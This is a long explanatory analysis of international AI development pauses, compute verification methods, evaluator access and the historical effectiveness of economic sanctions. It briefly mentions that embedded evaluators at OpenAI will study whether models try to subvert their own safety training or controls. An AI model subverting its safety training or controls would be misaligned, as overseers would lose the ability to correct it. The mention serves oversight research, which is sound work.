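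| Both countries advance | 40% | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 20% | 0.6 |

The payoff of 2.5, for example, is a 90 percent chance of getting both survival (worth 1) and half of the control (worth 2), minus 0.2 for pausing, or 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2. The threat to restart is credible because a country that discovers cheating gets 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from waiting.

A cheater that the other country catches in time gets 1.0, and one that escapes gets 3.2. If the chance of being caught in time is 32 percent, a cheater can expect about 2.5, which is no better than complying. Detection can therefore deter cheating even when it is far from certain. But a government might still miscalculate and break out, and it would then succeed 68 percent of the time.

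The burden of monitoring also can't exceed the benefit of the agreement. Gan measures monitoring by the average number of discoveries per month it would produce during a breakout, and assumes it lowers each country's payoff by 27 times that number. Each country's payoff is 1.5 higher if both pause than if they race, so neither will accept monitoring that lowers its payoff by more than 1.5. This limits monitoring to 0.056 discoveries per month, and at that rate it takes 6.89 months to reach a 32 percent chance of discovery. Gan calls this period the critical window. If a breakout can succeed in less time, the monitoring needed to deter it would lower each country's payoff by more than the agreement raises it.

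### The shrinking response window

The response window becomes shorter during the pause, even if both countries comply. Gan assumes that each country's computing power keeps doubling every six months while development is paused. The follower begins six months behind the leader. If it broke the pause on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up, because most of its progress comes from copying the leader and there is less left to copy as the gap closes. Two years into the pause, the follower has sixteen times as much computing power and could catch up in less than half the time.

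| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Value of pausing, after monitoring costs | Can cooperation continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 | No |

A race is worth 1.0 to each country, so by month 24 both would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. The window falls below the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. Before then, the countries can sustain the pause, but both will race if each expects the other to.

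The date depends heavily on the price of monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can continue through month 31.8. After that, the planned end of the 36-month pause would come before a breakout could succeed. If it costs twice as much, the countries need a window of 13.79 months but have only 12, so the agreement cannot start.

Closer rivals have less time to cooperate. A follower that was six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. No agreement could then start at the original price of monitoring, although one could start at half that price. The countries can also cooperate for longer by making the pause more valuable. If the follower commits to as much safety research as the leader and inspectors can confirm it, cooperation can continue through month 25.5.

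Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had already argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that deterrence would probably slow AI progress for a while but not halt it permanently. Gan's model gives one reason why, and it also provides a test for long pauses such as the one in Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the United States and China stop frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040.

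These dates depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. Gan took the follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from another AI Futures Project scenario, and had no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control. The leader could also break out, and the main example fixes the follower's response time at 12 months. If growing computing power shortened that time as well, cooperation could end at month 12.4.

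The assumed risk of catastrophe matters just as much. The payoffs use a 40 percent risk in a race, but the scenario behind the model implies 80 percent. At 80 percent, a leader that caught the follower cheating early in the pause would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months, when safety research has made a race less dangerous, and cooperation can then last only until month 10.4. A higher risk gives the countries more reason to agree to a pause, but it can also make them less willing to respond to cheating.

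Gan's model also contains no sanctions, and the other country responds to cheating by resuming development. Suppose sanctions were added to the model that lowered the payoff of a cheater caught within the window by a further 1.0. A 22 percent chance of timely discovery would then be enough to deter cheating, and the critical window would fall from 6.89 months to about 4.4. But this calculation assumes that the sanctions are certain and do not hurt the country imposing them, and these are the assumptions that Barrett's theory gives most reason to doubt.

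### Gradual advantages and decisive breakouts

Weaker testing mostly helps a country gradually, as its developers release models somewhat earlier, save some money and win some customers. Slow penalties can offset this advantage. Suppose an exemption from testing is worth 10 a month to a government, and that sanctions begin six months later and cost it 15 a month. The government comes out ahead at first, but by month 18 it has lost as much as it has gained, and it falls further behind each month after that.

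The government could instead cancel the exemption as soon as the sanctions began and keep the 60 it had already gained. To remove that profit, the senders would have to continue the sanctions for four months after the government gave in. This conflicts with their main means of persuading it to give in, which is the promise to lift sanctions.

The same sanctions would do almost nothing to deter a government that could quickly gain a decisive lead. If it could do so in nine months, the sanctions would have cost it only 45 by then. Afterwards it might be able to ignore them, or to make the countries that imposed them lift them.

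Defenders of AI agreements reply that verification can keep a cheater's lead short. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on AI chips that could report reliably on their own use, make this argument with a simple model of two rival powers. They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1, and the value of a catastrophe or of losing the race at 0. Cheating does not pay if

value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × cheater's chance of winning < 1.

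If winning is worth 1.5 and a race carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, a country needs at least a 74 percent chance of winning to gain from cheating. When detection is fast, the other side starts racing almost at once, and the cheater's chance stays close to 50 percent. If the risk of catastrophe exceeds one in three, a country gains nothing by cheating, even if it is sure to win.

Fast detection may be possible. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors with access to data centres and their staff could make unapproved training runs extremely hard to hide. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 promising verification methods, some aimed at secret projects.

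The reassuring result depends on how much a government wants to win. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, cheating is worthwhile with only a 56 percent chance of winning, which even a short head start might provide. Aarne and Petrie also count defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe. They acknowledge that most states would prefer defeat to catastrophe, which would make cheating somewhat more tempting.

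Governments also have to decide to act once they detect cheating. Sanctions may require a vote, a legal basis and agreement among several governments, all of which take time. Even resuming development may not be immediate. In Gan's example, a one-month delay between discovery and restart means cooperation ends at month 14.8 instead of month 18.9, and a two-month delay means it ends at month 10.9.

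## How would anyone know that a country had weakened its standards?

In the story of Country A, ministers told reporters about the exemption from testing, so A's partners did not have to discover it themselves. A government can also weaken the same rule without announcing the change.

| What A's government does | What other countries can see | What could trigger a sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Repeals the testing law | The repeal, as soon as A publishes it | The repeal itself |
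| Postpones the law | The new date and the official reason | A missed deadline that the agreement had fixed |
| Stops enforcing the law | Few inspections or fines, which could also mean that developers are complying | A missing test report that A had to supply |
| Exempts a secret or military project | Perhaps nothing | An undeclared data centre, or a refusal to admit inspectors |

A sanction needs a trigger that both sides can recognise. If a country's partners threaten to act whenever it "weakens safety to compete", the country can dispute both the weakening and the motive, and its ministers cannot tell beforehand which decisions would bring the penalty. There is much less to dispute if the trigger is a developer releasing a model without filing a test report. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agreement can also make refusing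 to cooperate a violation in itself. Inspectors then do not have to prove what they were prevented from seeing.

Promises about military AI are the hardest to use as a trigger for sanctions, because breaches are hard to verify. In November 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own, but neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, rated six kinds of AI agreement by how well states could verify them. They judged that states could not yet verify rules on the computing done in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. For rules on AI-enabled weapons, they expected the prospects to improve only from "very limited" to "limited".

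### Compute thresholds as triggers

Computing power is a convenient trigger because people can count it. The total for a training run is roughly the number of chips, times the useful operations each performs per second, times the length of the run in seconds. An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 10,000 H100s would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about a month.

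*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. In other proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the ban starts at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷. Negotiators would have a lot to settle, but once they agreed on a limit, a breach would be identified by comparing the number of operations in a training run with that limit.

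The arithmetic needs reliable figures, but the EU depends on developers to report their own training computation and has no independent technical way to check it, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

### What outsiders can check

Tracking new chips is feasible because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the specialised memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten expect an agreement could track every new AI chip from the factory to its data centre.

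Chips already sold are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It identified the buildings for only 15 percent of the total, but it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the remaining chips too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, a hundred times the number in the example above. That figure is an upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster and isn't evidence that one exists.

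Satellite images can reveal data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100 chips, largely by showing their cooling equipment. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed every one below it. The 10-megawatt figure rests on this one open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state could hide a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Smaller sites will also matter more as algorithms improve.

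Electricity records can show that a site has a heavy, constant load, but smelters and paper mills have such loads too. Ansari found no published study of how often someone monitoring power use would mistake other work for AI training.

Checking a known chip's location would be cheap. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

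A chip's location does not reveal what it is doing. Software that analyses power use and network traffic has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy in tests where the operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it on operators who try to disguise what their chips are doing.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six ways of checking how a country uses its chips. Their scheme covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Owners would declare their large clusters and what they run on them, and other states would check that these declarations were true and complete. Each of the six methods could in principle be enough on its own, so the others would still provide a check if one failed.

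1. *Security features in the chips.* The chips keep signed records of their work, which could show exactly how a developer produced a model. Some of these features already exist, but researchers have repeatedly broken similar ones. Replacing four million insecure chips with H100s would cost about $120 billion.
2. *Network taps.* Devices that both sides have examined sample the data passing between chips, and analysts compare it with the declared work. States could add taps to existing chips, but engineers still have to develop them, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips.
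3. *Sensors.* Meters record power use and other physical signs of activity, while a separate secure computer repeats random parts of the declared training to see whether the results match. Together they could expose undeclared work. The methods need more research, and states would have to pay for the sensors and the secure computers.
4. *Whistleblower programmes.* Employees can report any kind of violation through a confidential channel. Such programmes need no new technology, but they depend on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are to the project.
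5. *Interviews.* Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies. Interviews are also simple to start, and their value depends on how well people can lie.
6. *National intelligence.* Governments already spy on each other's AI programmes without needing permission. Other countries can rarely check the evidence, however, and spying can itself damage relations.

The layers that rely on people could provide some assurance soon, but the technical ones will take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. If chipmakers started at the end of 2026, they would finish in mid-2032 at the earliest. Ansari rated 20 hardware-related mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. On-site inspection is an important exception because it is possible today,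 although inspectors cannot watch every site continuously.

### Why the quality of tests is harder to verify

Even if all six layers worked, they would show only that a developer had run a certain test on a certain model and obtained a certain score. Baker and colleagues treat whether the test was any good as a separate, unsolved problem. Inspectors who disagree about computing power can recount the chips, but they have no agreed unit for measuring how well a test detects danger.

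Testing may also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks appear while a company is using a model internally, and many depend on the company's monitoring and controls as much as on the model.

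Amodei's plan starts with evaluators inside the company, who can examine these things. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company began hosting a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, in October 2026. METR will publish its risk assessments, although some of the evidence is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to release. At OpenAI, six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own safety training or controls. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasises that the team may publicly describe the limits on its work.

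This right is valuable because a company can give less access than it promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's agreements with four assessors but argues the agreements do not provide the employee-level access Altman had pledged. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear procedures for raising an alarm.

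Evaluators' reports on AI companies could help other governments notice that a country had stopped enforcing its rules. But those governments would have to trust evaluators who work on terms they negotiated with the company. They would also have to decide whether a bad report reflected the state's policy or only the company's conduct.

Automatic penalties suit standards whose breach is easy to establish, such as a duty to keep a listed law in force, declare large data centres, report training above a threshold or admit inspectors. A promise to test "adequately" is a poor basis for them. Negotiators could make part of that promise checkable, for example by requiring that independent evaluators have a stated level of access and publish a report before a model is released. A government could satisfy such a rule while the tests became perfunctory, so experts would still need to review their quality.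 Their criticism might lead to questions and pressure, but it would be too open to dispute to trigger a trade penalty by itself.

### Openness and secrets

Many of these checks would let foreign inspectors or devices into some of a country's most valuable facilities. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the risk of such access is the main obstacle to arms control. In its model, one state could arm in secret and another wants to monitor it. Monitoring has to make cheating likely enough to be discovered without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

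Suppose the monitoring state needs a 60 percent chance of catching a violation. If any inspection that gives it more than a 40 percent chance also exposes the other state's military weaknesses, no level of inspection will satisfy both states. The monitoring state needs a higher chance of detection when the other state could arm quickly or would gain a great deal by doing so.

States can do without inspections if spying alone gives them a good enough chance of catching a cheat. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit the building of large warships, which they could monitor through espionage, but did not agree on comparable limits for armies and air forces. Broader limits would have required inspections, which Britain resisted because it feared revealing its own weaknesses.

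In Coe and Vaynman's model, the two states could always reach a deal if openness exposed no secrets, even if cheating might bring a decisive weapon. With good enough monitoring, the other state would learn of cheating immediately and could respond as fast as it would have without a deal. Coe and Vaynman assume that revealing secrets is the only drawback of monitoring. Gan's model gives less reason for hope because monitoring can cost more than the agreement is worth.

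They expect openness and security to conflict most when inspectors must look closely to tell a forbidden activity from an ordinary one, and when other secrets are kept in the same place. AI has both problems. The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, and data centres also hold customers' data, valuable algorithms and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anyone who copied the weights would have the model itself.

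Large data centres are more like the warships, since other countries can find them without permission. States could probably verify a limit on the number or size of these sites well before they could verify a rule about what happens inside them. Coe and Vaynman's reasoning also implies that inspections are less risky for a country with a free press and civilian-owned data centres than for one whose government keeps more secrets. Military data centres would be the hardest to open to inspectors in any country.

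Engineers may be able to reduce the conflict. A developer could load a model, and an inspector could load a test, onto a computer that both have examined. The computer would release only the result, perhaps just a pass or a fail. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried an early version with Anthropic and OpenMined. Harack and colleagues suggest building a whole data centre that both sides verify and that could run such private checks.

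Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* considers adversaries' unwillingness to make any deal a more basic obstacle. Besides setting up their hotline for AI incidents, the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on superintelligence, as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. That is still far from admitting each other's inspectors. Chinese and Western researchers went further in November with *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which examines how the two countries could turn broad safety goals into claims that each can check.

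### Who would decide

After inspectors find an undeclared training run, someone has to decide whether it was a violation. A technical body would be the most credible judge of the facts. It could also review how well each country enforces its rules, as evaluators already do for controls on illicit finance. It would be less suited to judging a government's motives, and states may not want the body's officials to decide whether to start a trade war. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, refers apparent violations to governments, mainly through the UN Security Council.

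A political council could weigh the consequences of a ruling, but its members might protect themselves or their allies. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty run by a council, with the United States and China as its first members and a technical body to coordinate verification. If both members had to agree on every ruling, either could block a finding against itself. The draft treaty partly guards against this by supporting each power's own efforts to verify compliance.

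A state that judges for itself can act quickly and without anyone's consent. But it may be unable to share the intelligence behind its judgment, and it may have commercial reasons to find a rival guilty. Some of these problems would be avoided if a technical body published the facts and each state chose its own response. Partners would then find it easier to join the sanctions, or to refuse if the evidence was weak.

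### False accusations and the standard of proof

Coe and Vaynman's model allows monitoring to miss a violation but never to report one that did not happen. Real monitoring makes both mistakes, and false alarms can outnumber true ones. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 data centres, two of which are running forbidden training. Their method catches 95 percent of violations and wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent sites. It will flag about 50 innocent sites and probably both guilty ones, so only about 4 percent of the alarms will be correct.

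If inspectors run a second, independent check on the flagged sites with the same error rates, about 42 percent of the remaining alarms will be correct. A third check raises the figure to 93 percent. This strongly supports using several layers of verification, provided that they do not all produce the same errors.

False accusations also weaken deterrence. In the earlier invented example, a 40 percent chance of a penalty of 300 was enough to deter a government that could gain 100 by cheating. If the government also had a 10 percent chance of being penalized when innocent, cheating would add only 30 percentage points to its risk. The extra expected penalty would be 90, less than the gain of 100, so the government would cheat.

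In 2002 US intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction. According to Coe and Vaynman, the agencies based this almost entirely on presumption, because Iraq had hidden its programmes so well before that a lack of evidence did not surprise them. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow the regime. Refusing an inspection can therefore justify a limited penalty for the refusal, but it does not prove that a country has a secret AI project.

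More severe responses could require stronger proof. Baker and colleagues suggest that states facing ambiguous evidence could ask for clarification, investigate further, demand closer monitoring or a temporary halt to some computing, and impose partial penalties. To judge whether a government was behind a company's violation, states would check whether it had reported the company. A government that should have noticed the violation but stayed silent would look complicit. These steps take time, and a long investigation could use up the time available to respond.

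## How often do economic sanctions change what governments do?

Estimates of how often sanctions work range from 4 percent of cases to more than half. Researchers disagree about which cases to include and what counts as success. No government has yet imposed sanctions over AI safety standards, so the evidence comes from other disputes, mostly about wars, human rights and trade.

### Four ways of counting

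The best-known count is by Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. They studied 174 episodes between 1914 and 2000 and split those with several targets, goals or phases, which gave them 204 observations. They scored each observation from 1 to 4 on how far the sender got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They counted it as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more, which required both to be at least 3.

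By this standard, sanctions succeeded 34 percent of the time. Counting the first score alone would raise the figure to 54 percent, because senders often achieved their goals mainly through other means, such as military force. Even the 34 percent includes cases in which the sender partly achieved its goal and the sanctions contributed only modestly.

In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) reviewed the 40 successes that an earlier edition of the same study had listed among 115 cases. He accepted five. He attributed 18 of the others to force or the threat of force, found no evidence in eight that the target had made the concession, excluded six that were not economic sanctions by his definition, and judged three unclear. Pape wanted to know whether economic pressure alone could change a state's political behaviour, so he also left out ordinary trade disputes.

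Kimberly Ann Elliott, a co-author of the original study, disputed Pape's conclusions, and he answered in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. The study's 2007 edition, which she co-wrote, treats sanctions as usually one of several measures, which can help produce a result without being sufficient for it. Pape's question is more relevant to a coalition that has ruled out force. But his figure excludes trade disputes, so it may be too pessimistic for AI, where a dispute over product testing could be partly about trade.

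Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014) collected 1,412 cases of threatened or imposed sanctions in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945–2005*. According to the success rates reproduced in the course notes *Sanctions Effectiveness*, the target gave in at least partly in 27 percent of cases, or 41 percent if negotiated settlements also count as successes. Excluding the 388 cases whose final outcome is missing raises these rates to 38 and 56 percent.

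The largest collection of data on sanctions is the Global Sanctions Data Base, whose latest release covers 1,794 cases from 1950 to the end of 2025 but excludes threats of sanctions. Using an earlier release, The New York Times (2022) reported that sanctions had at least partly achieved about half of their stated goals. But the compilers judge success from official statements, and a government that wants to end its sanctions has a reason to call them a success.

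The success rate also depends on whether cases that have not ended are counted. In *Economic Sanctions*, Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024) used the database to examine 455 cases of sanctions meant to defend human rights. About 40 percent had ended in full or partial success, and another 40 percent were still in force. The success rate was therefore about 40 percent if all cases are counted, or about two thirds if only those that had ended are.

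| Source | Cases | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues | 204 observations, 1914–2000 | The sender at least partly achieved its goal, and sanctions contributed | 34% |
| Pape | 115 cases, 1914–1990 | The target conceded because of sanctions, without force | 4% |
| Morgan and colleagues | 1,412 threats and sanctions, 1945–2005 | The target gave in at least partly; the higher rates include settlements | 27–56% |
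| Global Sanctions Data Base | Sanctions imposed since 1950 | Official statements indicate that the sender at least partly achieved its goal | About 50% of goals |

Suppose a country meets one of three demands after two years of sanctions and a naval blockade. Pape would count this as a failure for sanctions because force was involved, while Morgan and colleagues would count it as a success because the country partly gave in. Hufbauer and colleagues would first have to decide how much of the result to credit to the blockade.

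### Threats that never become sanctions

Counting only imposed sanctions leaves out the cases that matter most for deterrence, where a government expects sanctions to hurt enough that it gives in when threatened or never breaks the rule. Governments that end up under sanctions have mostly decided already that they can bear them. The political scientist Daniel Drezner therefore argued that researchers should begin their analysis when sanctions are threatened, rather than when they are imposed.

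Suppose 100 governments are tempted to drop an AI testing rule and their partners threaten sanctions. Seventy keep the rule. The partners sanction the other 30, and six of those restore it. A study that counted only imposed sanctions would report a success rate of 20 percent, although 76 of the 100 governments ended up with the rule in force.

But 76 percent could be far too high. If 50 of the 70 governments would have kept the rule anyway, the threat changed the decisions of only 20, and penalties made a difference in 26 cases altogether. Nobody can observe what a government would have done without the threat. Early and Cilizoglu (2020) add that even the start of an episode is hard to identify, since a threat can change a target's behaviour before any sanction exists.

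The available studies suggest that threats work better than imposed sanctions. Felbermayr and colleagues report that targets change their policies in over half of cases when threats and imposed sanctions are counted together. Threats work better when the demand is precise, when people inside the target country can influence the policy, and when the expected cost is high. *Success of Economic Sanctions Threats* (Walentek and colleagues, 2021) also found that threats become much more effective as the cost to the target rises.

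Most of this evidence comes from disputes about trade and other economic matters. Game Theory 101's *The TIES Database* notes that only about a quarter of the cases Morgan and colleagues collected concern security, and that senders never imposed almost half of the sanctions they threatened. In some of those cases the target gave in, and in others the sender was presumably bluffing.

Sanctions that fail against one country may still deter others. Felbermayr and colleagues argue that senders have to punish some governments that will not yield, because otherwise nobody would believe the next threat. Hufbauer and colleagues cite one of the few direct measurements of deterrence, a statistical study by Petrescu (2007) of sanctions against countries in military conflicts. The sanctions modestly reduced the chance that the target or similar countries would start new conflicts over the next five years.

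### When sanctions succeed

Success rates vary a good deal with the demand and the target. The following figures come from Hufbauer and colleagues.

| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Modest demand, such as freeing a political prisoner | 51% |
| More ambitious demand | 30% |
| Friendly relations before the dispute | 46% |
| Neutral relations | 33% |
| Hostile relations | 19% |
| Democratic target | 47% |
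| Autocratic target | 28% |

These are simple comparisons, and the conditions overlap. In a regression that includes them together, several are no longer statistically significant. The difficulty of the demand, the target's type of government, its relations with the sender and the cost of the sanctions are the most robust factors.

Successful sanctions cost the target 3.3 percent of its national income on average, and failed ones cost 1.6 percent. The gap was much wider in disputes over major non-military policy changes, where successful sanctions cost 5.5 percent and failed ones 0.7 percent.

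A target's trade dependence on the sender helps sanctions succeed only a little. On average, the sender accounted for 33 percent of the target's trade in successful cases and 29 percent in failures. Very close trade ties can weaken sanctions, because firms in the sender country have so much to lose that they evade the rules. *Sanctions Effectiveness* summarises work by Bapat and Kwon, who argue that this creates another selection problem. Targets tend to give in to threats when trade is moderate, so senders mostly impose sanctions where trade is either too small to give them leverage or too large for firms to comply.

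Cooperation among the countries imposing sanctions made no difference to the overall success rate. But when the goal was ambitious, such as weakening a country's military or forcing another major change of policy, successful attempts had more international support than failed ones. Countries also seek help mainly in difficult cases, which could hide some of the benefit of cooperation. However, large coalitions often weaken their sanctions to reach agreement, and Sabatini and Isard (2025) report that enforcement suffers when several governments impose different sanctions and struggle to coordinate them.

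Successful sanctions lasted 4.4 years on average, compared with 8.4 years for failed ones. Hufbauer and colleagues conclude that governments should impose harsh sanctions at once, since gradual ones give the target time to find new suppliers and rally its people. The durations are weak evidence for this, because easy disputes end quickly however sanctions are imposed, and governments often keep failed sanctions in place to avoid admitting failure.

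Richard Nephew, who helped design American sanctions on Iran, gives a more flexible account in his book *The Art of Sanctions*. He describes sanctions as a contest between the pain the sender inflicts and the target's resolve to bear it. He says the sender should work out the least it would accept, find out what the target cares about and where it is vulnerable, and increase the pain there while watching for signs that resolve is weakening. The sender should also say clearly what would end the sanctions and be prepared to recognise that they have failed.

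Harsher sanctions can increase a government's resolve, or fail to hurt the people who make the decisions. Pape argues that nationalism makes people willing to suffer a great deal rather than obey foreigners, and that rulers can shift the burden onto their opponents.

A promise of sanctions relief gives the target a reason to comply if it believes the promise. In September 2025 the United States authorised some transactions with Belarus's state airline, which was then under sanctions. News outlets speculated that the United States did this in exchange for the release of 52 prisoners, according to Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2025). A bargain like this is easy to believe because each side can immediately see whether the other has kept it.

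Sanctions relief is often uncertain. Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Sanctions Data Base*, found that senders seldom lift sanctions. A target that expects sanctions to continue whatever it does has nothing to gain by complying. When senders do lift them, the target can benefit quickly. Kwon, Nagengast and colleagues (2026), in *From imposition to lifting*, estimated that complete trade sanctions eliminate about 58 percent of trade between sender and target, but that trade on average recovers surprisingly fast afterwards, whereas some earlier studies had found lasting damage.

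### Russia since 2022

The United States and its allies publicly threatened Russia with severe sanctions, but it still launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The allies then imposed what Yalcin and colleagues describe as the most comprehensive sanctions ever directed at a major economy. They froze much of the Russian central bank's foreign reserves, cut large banks off from the SWIFT payment messaging system, banned new investment and restricted sales of advanced technology. They also bought less Russian energy.

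The losses were smaller than these measures might suggest. Yalcin and colleagues estimate that Russia's trade with the sanctioning countries fell by about 24 percent relative to its trade with other countries. The effects were largest for the American and Canadian sanctions and smallest for the British and Japanese ones. Even within the European Union, where members share most of their sanctions, the effects were much greater for Sweden and Poland than for Malta and Latvia.

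The effect on the whole Russian economy is harder to measure. The ESCP Geopolitics Institute (2026) points out that war spending and commodity prices changed at the same time, so it recommends judging each sanction by its own objective. The financial restrictions did well by that test, because they greatly reduced Russia's access to foreign funds.

Much of the trade Russia lost to sanctions moved to other countries. No country in Latin America, Africa or the Middle East sanctioned Russia. China and India together bought 26 percent of Russia's crude oil exports in 2021 and close to 75 percent in early 2023. Cheaper oil would explain part of this shift, but Yalcin and colleagues found that Russia's trade with China, India and Turkey also became easier, independently of price. They think the gains from this could offset or even exceed Russia's losses.

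Senders can respond with *secondary sanctions*, penalties on third parties that trade with the target. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas paid the United States 8.9 billion dollars for handling payments for countries under American sanctions. Felbermayr and colleagues cite an estimate that pressure on third countries has cost Cuba considerably more than the American embargo has directly. Steptoe reported in May 2025 that a bill for further Russia sanctions had over 80 sponsors in the US Senate. That August President Trump put an extra 25 percent tariff on Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil.

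Such penalties make evasion costlier, but they start new disputes with countries whose help the sanctioning governments may need. Hufbauer and colleagues consider forcing cooperation this way seldom worthwhile, and note that Britain and other countries passed laws forbidding their firms to comply with such American rules. The approach also depends on a strong position in finance or trade, so a coalition of small countries could not expect a large foreign bank to pay its fines.

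The sanctions against Russia did not achieve their main demand, as Russia was still fighting in Ukraine three years into the war. Perrotta Berlin (2026), in *Sanctions Against Russia*, concludes that deterrence failed but that sanctions limited Russia's revenues and its access to advanced technology. Felbermayr and colleagues recall that in 2022 almost all scholars predicted serious economic damage without a withdrawal, and that most still supported severe sanctions, partly to discourage other governments from starting wars.

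If a large country lowered its AI standards, sanctions might likewise slow its developers without persuading its government to restore the standards. The slowdown could still be useful to the countries imposing the sanctions, but it would do little to deter a government that had expected it and thought it worth bearing.

### Harm to civilians

Sanctions can also kill people who have no influence over the policy in dispute. Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot (2025), in *The Lancet Global Health*, compared death rates in 152 countries over five decades. They estimated that sanctions imposed without the UN's authority cause about 564,000 deaths a year (range 368,000 to 761,000). They found no statistically clear effect from UN sanctions.

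It is hard to isolate the effect of sanctions on death rates because governments tend to impose them on countries already suffering from war, repression or economic collapse, which also raise death rates. Felbermayr and colleagues complain that much research on the effects of sanctions ignores this problem. The *Lancet* study used several statistical methods to deal with it, but its total still depends on how well they work. The estimate is therefore better evidence that the harm can be very large than of its exact size.

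Data on the effects of sanctions can be unreliable, and the best-known measure of suffering under the UN sanctions on Iraq was wrong. A 1999 survey suggested that child deaths had risen enormously, and the figure of half a million dead children became famous. Later surveys found no such rise, and Dyson and Cetorelli concluded in 2017 that the Iraqi government had manipulated the earlier results. Ordinary Iraqis still suffered under the embargo.

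Governments have largely given up complete trade embargoes, partly because of concern about civilians. Such embargoes affected about 3 percent of country pairs in the early 1990s and have affected less than 0.1 percent since 2003. Researchers disagree about whether narrower sanctions work as well. In the study by Hufbauer and colleagues, sanctions that combined finance, imports and exports succeeded 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for trade measures alone. Felbermayr and colleagues cite other research in which targeted sanctions usually did better than broad ones.

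Sanctions limited to chips or AI products would be much less likely than an embargo to cause hunger or medicine shortages, but they might do too little economic harm to change the target government's mind. If a coalition then extended them to banks and general trade, it would put civilians at risk over a testing rule, which voters in its member countries might find hard to accept.

### Sanctions over AI standards

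Country A's partners in the earlier story would start with some advantages, because they are on friendly terms with A, trade with it, and want it to restore one rule. If A's government sees the tests as a minor burden, the dispute resembles the modest ones that sanctioning countries win about half the time. But if it believes that testing would make it lose the lead in AI, it will treat the demand as a threat to its security, and the 30 percent success rate for ambitious demands is a better guide.

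Most of the conditions for successful sanctions are unfavourable between the United States and China. In the study by Hufbauer and colleagues, sanctions between hostile countries had low success rates, and no sender got a hostile target to make a major non-military policy change. Drezner found that sanctions work less well when both sides expect further conflict, because a concession now could weaken the target in the next dispute. China is also an autocracy, and both economies are large enough to redirect a great deal of trade.

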